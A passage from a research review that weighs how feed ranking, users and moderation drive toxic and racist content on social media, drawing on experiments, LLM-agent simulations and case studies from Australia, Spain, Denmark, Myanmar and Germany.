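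|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed, usual ranking | 19 | 10 | 38 |
| Toxic posts viewed, random posts | 14 | 13 | 19 |
| Change in all posts viewed | −14% | no drop | −23% |
| Change in toxic posts shared | −20% | no rise | −34% |

Overall, people saw 27% fewer toxic posts, but they spent 35% less time on the platform. Personalisation had been showing more toxic posts to people who engaged with them and fewer to everyone else. Random posts moved both groups' exposure towards the average, so people with the mildest feeds saw more toxic posts than before.

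The study's abstract in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026) attributes the 27% drop mainly to lower use by people with a strong interest in toxic posts. The averages in the full paper suggest a more even split. Viewing 14% fewer posts would alone have reduced the number of toxic posts viewed from 19 to about 16, and a less toxic mix accounts for the rest of the fall to 14. The split is similar for the most toxic fifth of users. Most of these users cut down rather than quit, and in a later survey they reported spending more time on other platforms, so some of the lost exposure on TipTop may have moved there.

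With the usual ranking, about 7.7 of every 100 posts viewed were toxic, compared with about 6.6 in the random feed. That is an increase of roughly 17%, which may be an underestimate. TipTop produced the random feeds by replacing each user's preference numbers with random ones close to the average user's, so if the ranking favours toxic posts for everybody, the random feeds could have kept some of that bias. The experiment is therefore a better test of personalisation than of ranking as a whole.

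### Why did people share more of the toxic posts they saw?

The chance that someone shared a toxic post after seeing it rose by 18%. Kalra interprets this as evidence that people seek out what they already like. They used the search function more, but searches led to only 0.01% of the posts they viewed, so this cannot explain much of the change. A simpler possibility is that some people forward a fairly steady number of such posts. Someone who sends two insulting posts a week to a WhatsApp group may still find two when the feed contains ten insulting posts instead of twenty, and the chance of sharing each one then doubles.

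Kalra's model divides the influence on sharing between the feed and the user's own taste:

toxic share of what a user forwards = (toxic share of the feed)^θ × (user's taste for toxic posts)^(1 − θ)

θ measures how much the feed influences what people forward. If it is 1, people forward whatever mix they see, and if it is 0, the feed has no influence. Kalra estimates it at 0.16. If someone's feed and forwarded posts are both 10% toxic, cutting the feed's toxic share to 5% would therefore reduce the toxic share of what they forward only to about 9%.

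The model implies that regulators should not expect much from a rule that simply turns off personalisation. Platforms would resist it because people would use them less, heavy viewers could move to services the rule doesn't cover, and people whose feeds contain little toxic content would see more of it. Kalra suggests regulating several platforms together and giving more varied feeds only to people with a strong interest in toxic content. In simulations, making 60% of those people's feeds random reduced toxic sharing mainly by changing what they shared. At 80% or more, the reduction came mainly from people using the platform less.

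These conclusions assume that tastes are fixed and that each person's feed already matched their taste before the experiment. If months of personalised posts had strengthened someone's interest in insults, the model would count all of that interest as the user's own. The average account dated from 2022, so many people had already used the ranked feed for some time. The survey found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups afterwards. This supports the view that tastes are hard to change, but ranking may still have helped form them.

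Outcomes other than sharing also matter. Kalra repeated parts of the analysis on toxic political posts, most of which targeted Muslims. A Muslim user who sees fewer of these posts benefits even if the people who like them share them as readily as before.

### Are a few hostile people responsible?

Hostile posting is uneven across users but not confined to a tiny group. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that most Twitter users in its sample had low average toxicity scores, but a significant fraction had posted at least one highly toxic tweet. Saveski and colleagues found that many mildly or moderately toxic users produced most of the toxicity in Twitter conversations. Reach may be concentrated among fewer users than posting is. Goel and colleagues found that highly hateful users started more than half of the large Twitter cascades in their study, although many of those cascades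 began with harmless posts.

There is better evidence that people who are hostile online are also hostile offline. *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (Bor and Petersen, 2021) tested the idea that people behave worse online because human psychology evolved for face-to-face conversation. Its eight studies, with 8,434 participants, included surveys in different countries and behavioural experiments, and found little support for this idea. People who were hostile in online political discussions were mostly driven by a desire for status, and were just as hostile offline. In Denmark, *Hostility in political debates online and offline* (Petersen and Bor, 2022) found that young men were the main aggressors and the main victims in both settings. A newer study of 30 countries, described in PsyPost's *Social media users tend to face more political hostility*, found the same overlap between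 online and offline hostility.

This weakens the claim that platforms turn peaceful people into aggressive ones, but ranking may still matter by showing aggressive people's posts to more users. A man who insults his neighbours' politics at a barbecue might upset six people, while a feed could show the same insult to 6,000. Bor and Petersen offer initial evidence that online discussions feel more hostile partly because hostile people are more visible there. Personality does not explain everything, since ordinary people in an experiment by Cheng and colleagues trolled more after being put in a bad mood and shown hostile comments.

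YouTube is the usual example of a platform where viewers supposedly look for extreme content rather than being led to it. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* used artificial accounts to follow trails of recommended videos and scored each video's political slant from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right). Along the trail, the average slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the most right-wing ones. Both shifts are very slight, although these accounts started near the ends of the scale and had little room to move.

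Other research suggests that recommendations play a larger role. *Systematic review*, which covers studies of problematic content on YouTube, found that six of seven studies of extremist content implicated the recommender. One of those studies tracked real viewing and found that 9.2% of participants had watched a video from an extremist channel. That figure shows that only a minority watched such videos, but not how they found them. Artificial accounts cannot show this either, because they have no interests of their own. It is plausible that most viewers seek out such videos, but testing this would require records of the searches, subscriptions and outside links that brought people to them. Political slant is also a poor measure of hatred, since a far-left or far-right video may not attack anyone.

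### A social network of simulated users

If hostility came mainly from ranking, a network without ranking should be healthier. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated such a network with 500 users. The language model GPT-4o-mini generated each user's actions from a profile based on an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users posted about news headlines, reposted others' posts and chose whom to follow.

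The users soon sorted themselves into partisan groups. A tenth of the users received 75% to 80% of all follows, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users were slightly more popular, but the correlation between partisanship and followers was only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower counts. In one of the five runs, the correlation was almost zero.

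The study's conclusion that these problems arise without recommendation algorithms needs a qualification. Only half of each simulated feed came from followed accounts. The other half consisted of strangers' posts that had already attracted many reposts, which is a simple form of engagement-based ranking. A fairer test is the version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order:

| | Popular strangers' posts | Newest strangers' posts |
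|---|---|---|
| Followers of the most-followed user | 203 | 56 |
| Inequality of followers (0 = equal, 1 = one user has them all) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Inequality of reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Partisan sorting | strong | about as strong |
| Link between partisanship and popularity | weak | stronger |

So the ranking caused much of the concentration of attention, but not the partisan sorting. Larooij and Törnberg blame a loop in which people repost what provokes them, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and the accounts they then follow shape what they see next. Older models with simple behavioural rules support part of this explanation. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes one model in which individual biases alone created echo chambers, and another in which algorithms made them stronger.

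The simulation tracked who followed and reposted whom, but it did not measure hateful or insulting speech. It is also unclear how far simulated users resemble real ones. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, rewrote the same character description in a different format and had the simulated players repeat a standard cooperation game. The rewrite changed cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points with one model but by one point with another. In their simulation of an echo chamber, polarisation depended on how they set up the network. Larooij and Törnberg's own review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that researchers often validated simulated platforms by checking that the text looked like social media posts, which is weak evidence that the users behaved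 like people.

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) has since had some success. It simulated 13,835 users and found that adding verified news to their feeds changed engagement in the same direction as in a comparable study of people. But it is easy to predict that people will read more news when there is more of it, and much harder to predict whether someone will answer an insult with another.

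### Weak moderation

Moderation could also explain much of what people see, because a hateful post removed within minutes has little time to spread. Twitter removed few hateful posts, even before Elon Musk bought the company. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used 540,000 labelled tweets from 21 September 2022 and checked five months later which were still online. By Twitter's own definition, 0.29% were hateful, a lower rate than in *HateDay*. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still up, including several that openly called for mass violence.

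Hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to disappear than harmless ones. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Widely seen hateful tweets were no more likely to be removed than obscure ones. Tonneau and colleagues calculate that the moderators Twitter reported having could have prevented about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets if software had sent them the tweets most likely to be hateful first. Preventing 80% of this engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Much of the hatred therefore stayed online because of how Twitter spent its money.

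Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022 and soon disbanded the volunteer council that advised the company on safety. In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) compared English posts from before and after the purchase. The sample was 4.7 million posts, according to The New Daily (2025). They found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher after the purchase than in the months before it, and that it stayed high until at least May 2023.

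The increase may not be due entirely to weaker moderation. It began just before the purchase, and Hickey and colleagues could not tie it to a particular policy. Some people may have joined or returned because they expected looser rules, while others left. The size of the increase also depends on which words are counted as hateful. According to an expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, another team got a different result and attributed the difference to one insult, a slur about intellectual disability that the team did not consider hate speech against a minority. The rate of hateful posts also does not measure how many people saw them, which depends partly on ranking.

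For Meta, the evidence is weaker still. When it loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025, it also announced that it would use automatic detection mainly for severe violations and rely on users to report the rest. But a ranked feed may show hateful posts mostly to people who are unlikely to report them. Meta's steady prevalence figure could also hide an increase. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 views were of posts that broke the old rules. If that number rose to 15 and the new rules allowed a third of those posts, Meta would still report 10. Only a count that uses the same definition before and after January 2025 could show whether users saw more hatred.

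### Why the shares of blame do not add up

Users, ranking and moderation multiply one another's effects, so the problem can't be divided into separate shares, such as half for users, a third for ranking and the rest for moderation. In an invented example, users write 200 hostile posts a day, each post gets 150 views if it stays up, and moderators leave 80% of them up. The result is 200 × 150 × 0.8 = 24,000 hostile views.

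| Change | Hostile views | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Users write 100 hostile posts instead of 200 | 12,000 | 50% |
| Ranking gives each post 100 views instead of 150 | 16,000 | 33% |
| Moderators leave up 40% instead of 80% | 12,000 | 50% |
| All three | 4,000 | 83% |

Each figure correctly shows how much views would fall if only that factor changed. The reductions are not each factor's share of the blame, because they add up to 133%, and no more than 100% of the views can be removed.

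The table also assumes that changing one factor doesn't affect the others, which is unlikely. Users learn from likes what to write next, so a ranking that gives hostile posts more views can lead users to write more of them. Moderation can also change who chooses to post, and *Spiral of Silence* (2025) models how this can make the remaining content more polarised even when the same rule is applied to every toxic post. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that a recommender keeps learning from how people react to an intervention, so the intervention's effect can change over time.

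Ranking can also change what users want, or at least whom they follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one engaged more and their opinions became more conservative, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026) explains that the ranking had already changed whom users regularly heard from. Someone who follows new activists because of the ranked feed will still see them in a chronological one. The study measured opinions, not hostility, but it shows why the ranking's past influence can look like the user's own taste in a test that turns ranking off.

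*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of loop. Readers arrive one at a time and see a ranked list of news articles whose political positions range from far left to far right. They are more likely to click on articles near the top and on those that match their views, and may then "highlight" an article, which stands for liking or sharing it. Every click adds one point to an article's popularity, and a highlight adds a bonus. The most popular articles move to the top for the next reader.

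Suppose 80 moderate left-wing readers click on a moderate article and 5% of them highlight it, while 20 far-left readers click on a far-left article and 30% of them highlight it. Without a bonus for highlights, the moderate article leads by 80 points to 20. With the model's maximum bonus of 100 points per highlight, the moderate article has 80 + 400 = 480 points and the far-left article has 20 + 600 = 620. The far-left article goes to the top, where moderate readers are more likely to click on it, and those clicks keep it there. It needed both the bonus and the far-left readers' higher rate of highlighting to rank first, so it makes little sense to ask which contributed more.

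Personalisation strengthens the loop. In the model, left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers get separate lists, so centrists' clicks no longer dilute the far left's influence on what the moderate left sees.

D'Ignazi and colleagues estimated these habits from real people's choices and then tested the loop with hundreds of participants. Compared with a neutral ranking, a personalised one with a large bonus led people to click on more extreme articles and widened the gap between what left-wing and right-wing readers chose. The experiment changed personalisation and the bonus together, so only the simulations show what each does separately. The experiment measured political extremity, not toxic or hateful speech. The same loop could favour hateful posts if the people who enjoy them react more often than other readers.

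## How do these features work on racist and ethnic hatred?

Most of the experiments on ranking, reactions and comments measured toxicity or hostility between political parties. Research on racism relies more on case studies, in which researchers read the posts and comments on a few pages or follow one controversy across several platforms. Case studies can show how people get racist messages past a platform's rules, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens or how much ranking contributes.

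### What the reviews found

Reviews of this research have found large gaps. In *Online Networks of Racial Hate*, a review of ten years of work on racism online, Bliuc and colleagues (2018) found that most studies were qualitative analyses of text, and they wanted more attention to the people under attack. They also found that organised groups and lone individuals used different channels and had different goals, but both were skilled at expressing racism.

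In *Racism, Hate Speech, and Social Media* (2021), Matamoros-Fernández and Farkas examined 104 articles and found that the articles covered too narrow a range of countries and platforms. Few drew on critical race theory, which treats racism as part of how institutions work, not only as individual prejudice.

Kakavand's review, *Far-right social media communication in the light of technology affordances*, adds that most researchers study one platform and generalise from it. They have mainly examined how the far right makes connections, reaches large audiences and copies material. They have barely studied persistence, searchability or identifiability (whether others can tell who is posting). They therefore know little about what happens when, for example, someone searches for an ethnic group and finds racist posts from years ago.

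The 2026 review by Clausen and colleagues covers hatred of sexual and gender minorities, so its results may not apply to racism. But they checked directly whether researchers had tested the role of affordances. Only two of the 145 papers mentioned affordances by name. Researchers blamed anonymity in the background or discussion of 26 papers, and visibility in 11, without testing the claim. Two papers did measure visibility, one of them by counting likes on hateful tweets. Those likes rose after Elon Musk bought Twitter. No paper covered collectivity or interactivity.

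Clausen and colleagues also found that 96% of the papers analysed text, 8% analysed images and 2% analysed video or sound. Of the 53 papers that used data from YouTube, only two looked at the videos, and the rest studied the written comments. This is a serious gap in research on racism, because much racist humour takes the form of images and clips.

### Adam Goodes and "platformed racism"

In *Platformed racism*, Matamoros-Fernández (2017) coined the title term for racism that arises from a platform's design, business model and rules, together with its users' habits. The term covers both how platforms spread and help produce racist messages and how their moderation can reproduce or reduce inequality. She studied the treatment of Adam Goodes, an Aboriginal star of Australian rules football, on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube.

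During a match in 2013, Goodes pointed out to security a 13-year-old girl who had been calling him an "ape". He then asked the public to support her and not blame her. He became Australian of the Year in 2014 and spoke about racism in his acceptance speech. In 2015 he celebrated on the field with an Aboriginal war dance. According to the National Museum of Australia, fans then booed him at every match with renewed intensity. He retired that year, and the league later apologised.

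The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Report “Adam Goodes for the Flog of the Year” Page*, a campaign group's briefing from the 2015 season, describes Facebook pages devoted to attacking Goodes. On the largest page, administrators and commenters insisted that the booing of Goodes had nothing to do with race. Some said he faked fouls to win free kicks, and others said he was the racist because he kept talking about racism. The group accepts that not all the booing was racist, but it found openly racist comments and memes on many of these pages.

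A moderator who sees only "he stages for free kicks" has no reason to remove the comment, and probably shouldn't. If it becomes part of a racist campaign, it does so because thousands of people aim it at Goodes, an Aboriginal player, and not at others who play the same way. Platformed racism therefore includes posts that would not count as hate speech on their own. The concept is useful for describing what happened to Goodes but hard to measure, since researchers would have to decide which complaints about his play were sincere.

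In 2016, after Goodes had retired, a Facebook page called AFL Memes posted an image comparing him to a gorilla. The New Daily (2016) reported that one user's objection got almost 200 likes, while a reply telling people to ignore what offended them got far fewer. But the objections were also comments on the post, so a ranking that rewards comments could have shown the image to more people. The page reportedly published a second gorilla comparison, which attracted little notice. Both posts later disappeared.

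Facebook once exempted "controversial humour" from its rules. According to the Online Hate Prevention Institute, the company dropped the exemption, at least for Australia, and hid pages of racist humour from Australian users. Similar pages reappeared in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Blocking a page in one country also leaves it available elsewhere.

### From a hint to open abuse

A political party that wants to keep its Facebook page has a reason to only hint at racism and let its followers express it openly. Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández (2016), in *Hate Speech and Covert Discrimination on Social Media*, found this pattern on the pages of seven Spanish far-right organisations between 2009 and 2013. They compared about 15,600 posts on these pages with 32,000 on the page of the Partido Popular, the mainstream conservative party that governed Spain from late 2011.

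The far-right parties' written posts did not contain open hate speech, but several repeatedly linked immigrants to crime. In a 2013 post, the party España 2000 stated that immigrants were four times as likely as Spaniards to be in prison and concluded, "more immigrants, more delinquency". Followers' comments were more openly hateful. Under posts about España 2000's protests against a planned mosque, one follower urged people to throw Molotov cocktails at mosques.

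The researchers describe a chain in which each participant passes responsibility to the next. Facebook's rules hold page owners responsible for what they post but not for the comments underneath, so the party can stay within the rules while its page fills with abuse. The comments still help the party because they make its page look busy and the ranking system can treat them as a sign of interest.

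The images were more explicit than these hints. For each page and year, two coders classified the ten photos with the most likes, shares and comments. Hostility to immigrants was the theme of 75% of these photos for Plataforma per Catalunya, 31% for España 2000 and at most 11% for each of the other five pages. None of the Partido Popular's top photos had this theme. Examples of the theme included pictures that portrayed Muslims as pigs and as people who favour stoning women.

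A picture of Muslims as pigs is hate speech under the United Nations definition, which includes images. Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández describe much of this material as covert, but the picture was covert only in that a search for hateful words would not find it. Their measure of open insults also counts political insults as well as racist and ethnic ones, because the word list included "marxista" and "rojos" ("reds").

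The popular photos don't show that hostility to immigrants increased engagement. If 75% of all the photos Plataforma per Catalunya posted attacked immigrants, then about 75% of its most popular ones would too, even if followers had no preference for such photos. To test whether hostile photos got more engagement, the researchers would have needed to code the unpopular photos as well. They also did not study how Facebook's algorithm distributed the posts.

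### Likes, angry faces and recommendations

On a racist page, a reaction can express hostility to the people in the post rather than to the post itself. Matamoros-Fernández gives examples in The Conversation's *How the use of emoji on Islamophobic Facebook pages amplifies racism*. A Belgian far-right party asked followers to vote on whether schools should adapt the school year to Islamic traditions by choosing one of two reactions. Polls like this typically include the angry face as an option. Followers also filled the comments with pig emoji and stickers of a vomiting cartoon character.

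Each of these angry faces was a vote for the party's message, and under Facebook's 2018 formula such a poll could have gained extra reach. Facebook later stopped counting angry reactions, but a party could use a heart or a thumbs-up instead. Social Media Lab's *I 👍Your Hate*, a summary of research on Telegram, reports that xenophobic posts about Venezuelan migrants attracted many positive emoji.

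On Reddit, members who share a prejudice can vote a cruel joke up the page. Massanari, who studied the site, adds that anyone could open a new forum and that unpaid volunteers moderated the forums. Her main cases were campaigns against women, so they show how votes could spread racist jokes but don't measure how often this happens.

Recommendations can then show the joke to people who did not follow the page. Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández state that racist behaviour on Facebook triggers recommendations of similar content, but they did not test this. The antisemitic feeds that testers produced on new Instagram accounts fit the claim. So do the results of ADL's *Algorithmic Amplification of Antisemitism and Extremism* (2023), in which three of four platforms recommended more hateful content to invented users who had searched for conspiracy theories and popular personalities.

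People who object to racist posts may also be shown more of them. For *Youth, Race and Social Media*, Woodger, Thompson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 809 people aged 16 to 24 from Black and other racial minorities in the United Kingdom, and spoke to 110 in interviews and focus groups. Many said that any response to racist content spread it further and brought more of it into their own feeds. Most of those interviewed had begun to avoid content about race.

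Epstein and colleagues suspected a similar loop on X. But the young people could not see how posts were ranked, and someone upset by a racist post may notice the next few more easily, so their reports don't prove that replies caused the change.

The survey found that 95% of respondents had encountered violent or abusive racial content, and 56% saw it at least once a week. These figures include videos of racist violence, such as the murder of George Floyd, which people often shared in protest, so they are not rates of hate speech. Meta funded the research, and the team recruited mainly through paid posts on Instagram, which may have attracted people with bad experiences to report.

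### Fake Muslim pages in Denmark

Some people have posed online as hateful members of a minority to make others react. In *Platformed antagonism*, Farkas, Schou and Neumayer (2018) followed 11 Danish Facebook pages in 2015 that claimed to belong to Muslims who were plotting to kill Danes and take over the country. The pages reused names, images and whole sentences, so the researchers concluded that the identities were false, but they could not find out who ran the pages.

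| Page | Days online | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehmet Dawah Aydemir (first page) | 4 | 12 | 10,426 |
| Mohammed El-Sayed | 3 | 5 | 3,851 |
| Ali El-Yussuf (first page) | 5 | 7 | 3,372 |
| Ali El-Yussuf (second page) | 12 | 17 | 3,159 |
| Islam – The Religion of Peace | 42 | 29 | 788 |
| The other six together | 1 to 30 each | 7 | 153 |

One post read, "Like this if you want me to leave the country", and received 1,572 likes. As with the Belgian party's poll, liking the post was a vote against a minority. Another page posted a video of someone urinating on a Danish flag, which received 95,000 views and 1,220 comments. A screenshot from the video received another 7,703 comments, more than a third of the total for all 11 pages.

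Most commenters believed the pages were real and treated them as evidence about Muslims in general. They called Muslims stupid, lazy or parasitic, used racist slurs and demanded closed borders. A minority replied that most Muslims were nothing like this, and a smaller group pointed out that the pages were probably fake. The administrators systematically deleted the comments that exposed the pages, so later readers saw less doubt in the thread than commenters had expressed.

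These threads fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that hostile first comments encourage more trolling, with similar hostility here aimed at an ethnic and religious group. *Anti-immigration and racist discourse in social media* (2019) also found that interaction between members of an open Facebook group shaped the racist feelings they expressed. But the Danish comments cannot show how much racism the pages created, because some commenters may have already held these views and used the pages to state them.

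Farkas and colleagues also mention the algorithmic spread of the posts, but they had no data on people's feeds. The posts could have spread through shares, ranking or links that outraged friends sent each other.

### Why removal often comes too late

Facebook banned hate speech and fake identities and kept deleting the Danish pages, but the page with the most comments received more than 10,000 in four days. The day after that page closed, a second one appeared under the same name. Danish users formed a group to find such pages and report them together. Farkas and Neumayer studied the group in *‘Stop Fake Hate Profiles on Facebook’* and concluded that volunteers could not solve the problem unless the company did more.

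Reporting also depends on who sees a post. The Spanish far-right pages belonged to networks of like-minded pages, many of them abroad. Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández argue that this made people who would find the pages' posts offensive less likely to see and report them, a problem that engagement-based ranking can also cause.

People who report racist content may find that the form does not let them explain what is wrong with it. When Matamoros-Fernández wrote about emoji, Facebook gave users no way to explain why a cute pig under a post about Muslims was hateful. In the British survey, 79% of the young people had reported racist abuse and received no answer or an unsatisfactory one, while 6% were satisfied. The survey does not show how many of the reported posts broke the platforms' rules. The researchers also suspect that people used the reporting system against them, because Instagram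 stopped approving their advertisements after hostile comments about a survey open only to minorities.

Removing the most obvious racist abuse may leave subtler racism in place. After England lost the final of football's Euro 2020 in July 2021, people sent racist abuse to the team's Black players. Rosamond's *Race and Risk* reports that Twitter took down more than 1,900 posts while the controversy continued to generate traffic. *Kneeling only goes to highlight your ignorance* analysed 6,850 tweets about players kneeling in protest against racism during the tournament. It found that people widely condemned the open abuse, but subtler racism, including denials that racism was a problem, gained support.

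### Myanmar

The gravest accusations against a social media company concern Facebook and the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. The state denies most of them citizenship. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson in Rakhine State, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. In 2018 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar concluded that senior generals should face investigation and prosecution for genocide.

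The mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in Myanmar, where for most users Facebook was the internet. It judged the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role". In its written report, the mission was more cautious about cause and effect. It called for an independent investigation of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and regretted that the company could not provide figures on hate speech in the country.

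Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) concludes that Facebook's algorithms actively promoted anti-Rohingya content and that Meta contributed substantially to the atrocities against the Rohingya. Some of its evidence comes from internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen. One document, from 2020, discussed a video of Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Muslim sermons. More than 70% of the video's views came from "chaining", in which Facebook suggests another video after the one a person has watched.

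This is good evidence that recommendations carried Wirathu's message to people who had not looked for it. But the document dates from three years after the army's campaign, and the figure does not measure amplification. If 70% of views of all videos came from such suggestions, the ranking gave his videos no advantage. The points system that Facebook introduced in early 2018 also came too late to explain the violence of August 2017. The earlier ranking also used likes, comments and shares, so it could have favoured hateful posts, but outsiders do not have the data to check.

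The failures of moderation are better documented. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problematic posts in early 2015. The New York Times reported the same year that members of Myanmar's military had secretly run Facebook pages posing as pages about pop stars and other entertainment, and had used them to spread hatred of the Rohingya. Like the Danish pages, these relied on false identities. Because the military backed them, the hatred was partly an organised campaign and not just content that ordinary users liked.

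Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and other officers in August 2018. That November, after an outside assessment it had commissioned, the company admitted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. The admission concerned prevention and moderation, and the company did not concede that its ranking had caused the violence.

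No one can calculate how many people would have lived if Facebook had used a chronological feed. Violence in Rakhine State in 2012 displaced more than 100,000 people, most of them Rohingya, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online. Mass violence therefore did not require Facebook, but the platform could still have made later violence easier to organise, or made more people willing to support it. With records of who saw which posts in 2016 and 2017, and whether each post reached them through a friend, a page or a recommendation, researchers could at least measure how much of the exposure came from ranking.

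### Internet outages and attacks on refugees in Germany

Links between online hatred and violence are hard to establish, even where the data are better. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a systematic review, notes that researchers disagree about how seeing hate affects bystanders. In the British survey, 58% of the young people said racial content on social media made them feel unsafe in their wider lives, but this does not show that posts led to attacks.

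Müller and Schwarz's *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021) is the best-known attempt to test the link to violence. The economists studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany, from vandalism to assault and arson, over about two years from 2015. They measured how much discussion of refugees appeared each week on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD, and how many people in each municipality used that page.

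Suppose, as an invented example, that towns where few people use the AfD's page have 4 attacks per 1,000 towns in a quiet week and 5 in a week with many posts about refugees. In towns where many people use the page, attacks rise from 4 to 8 per 1,000, an extra rise of 3. The posts could have caused this extra rise, or those towns could react more strongly to the same news about refugees. If the posts are responsible, the extra rise should disappear when people in those towns cannot get online.

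Müller and Schwarz found that when the AfD's Facebook page discussed refugees more, attacks on refugees rose more in places where the page was used more heavily. This link largely disappeared during local internet outages and disruptions to Facebook. Outages have technical causes that are unlikely to depend on local feeling about refugees, so the outage results are better evidence than a correlation between Facebook use and violence.

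The study still has weaknesses. Only some users of the AfD's page had made their location public, and they may not be typical. The researchers estimated general Facebook use by counting local users of Nutella's German page, a measure that critics doubted. An internet outage also cuts off news sites and messaging apps that attackers could use to organise, although this is less of a problem for disruptions to Facebook alone.

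The study measured posts about refugees, some of which would have been ordinary arguments about asylum policy rather than hate speech. It also did not test ranking, and a chronological feed would still have shown the AfD's posts to its followers. The results are therefore evidence that access to social media can contribute to violence, but not that engagement-based ranking does.

### Does technology get too much of the blame?

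Writers who use critical race theory argue that platforms reproduce society's existing racism, partly by treating it as a problem of a few extreme users. *Platform Racism*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, applies this argument to platforms' rules. After a white supremacist murdered 51 Muslims in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook promised to direct people who searched for white supremacist content to a group that helps people leave the movement. A 2020 report by the Tech Transparency Project found that Facebook did so in only 6% of cases. A civil rights audit found that Facebook's ban on "white nationalism" and "white separatism" covered content that used those phrases but not content that expressed the same ideology in other words.

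The essay also criticises a database that large platforms share to stop people from reposting terrorist images and videos. The database relied on a UN list of sanctioned individuals and groups, which included no right-wing extremists. The platforms therefore added jihadist propaganda in advance but right-wing material only after particular attacks. This difference came from a decision about which violence to treat as terrorism, not from ranking.

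The opposite criticism is that accounts based on affordances overstate the influence of buttons. Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández explicitly treat Facebook's features and its users as having equal agency. In their own data, though, the Partido Popular's page had the same like, share and comment buttons as the far-right pages, and none of its most popular photos attacked immigrants. The features alone did not produce that hostility, so much of the difference must come from what the parties chose to post and whom they attracted.

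Other cases fit this criticism. Spectators abused Goodes in stadiums, and the stereotypes of Muslims on the Danish pages were already common in far-right politics. Bor and Petersen found that people who were hostile in online political discussions were just as hostile offline. The same features can also help people who oppose racism. In the British survey, 89% of the young people had seen positive activism for racial justice on social media.

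Still, the features affected what racist users could do. Without the comment section, España 2000 could not have kept its own posts within the rules while its followers called for violence underneath. Someone in Denmark would have found it harder to pose as a series of murderous Muslims if pages had shown who owned them. The critical-race account better explains why these messages found a willing audience and why platforms wrote such narrow rules, while the affordance account better explains how the messages reached that audience and who avoided responsibility for them.

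Experiments support the case studies most clearly on comments and detection. Hostile comments make further hostility more likely, and moderation software misses much of the implicit hatred that the Spanish and Danish researchers found by reading. On ranking, the two kinds of research barely overlap, because the case studies describe racist content without a baseline feed, while the audits have a baseline but count toxic posts of every kind. Kalra's experiment in India comes closest to combining them, since most of the toxic political posts it examined targeted Muslims. But its toxicity score would have missed a polite warning that Muslims were taking over the country.

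## Which changes reduce hostile content, and at what cost?

Every simple change to ranking described so far has had a drawback. Chronological feeds made Facebook less reliable, random feeds reduced use of an Indian platform, and re-ranking by stated preference mainly hid posts from political opponents. Removing the angry-reaction weight seems to have had little downside for Facebook, but it changed only one of many signals.

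Some newer experiments use language models to find hostile posts, and others limit the accounts that write most of them. They mostly measure toxic speech or hostility between American parties, so their results may not hold for hate speech.

### Moving hostile political posts down the feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on X in the summer of 2024, without the company's help. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's For You feed and sent the posts to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties, and flagged posts that had at least four. It would probably flag "They are traitors, nobody should work with them, and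 they deserve whatever happens to them" but not "Their tax plan is a joke."

In one experiment, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for half the participants. In a parallel experiment, it added flagged posts to the feeds of half of another group. After three days without changes, each treatment ran for a week. The table compares the treated participants with their control groups. Feelings are measured on scales from 0 to 100.

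| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to flagged posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

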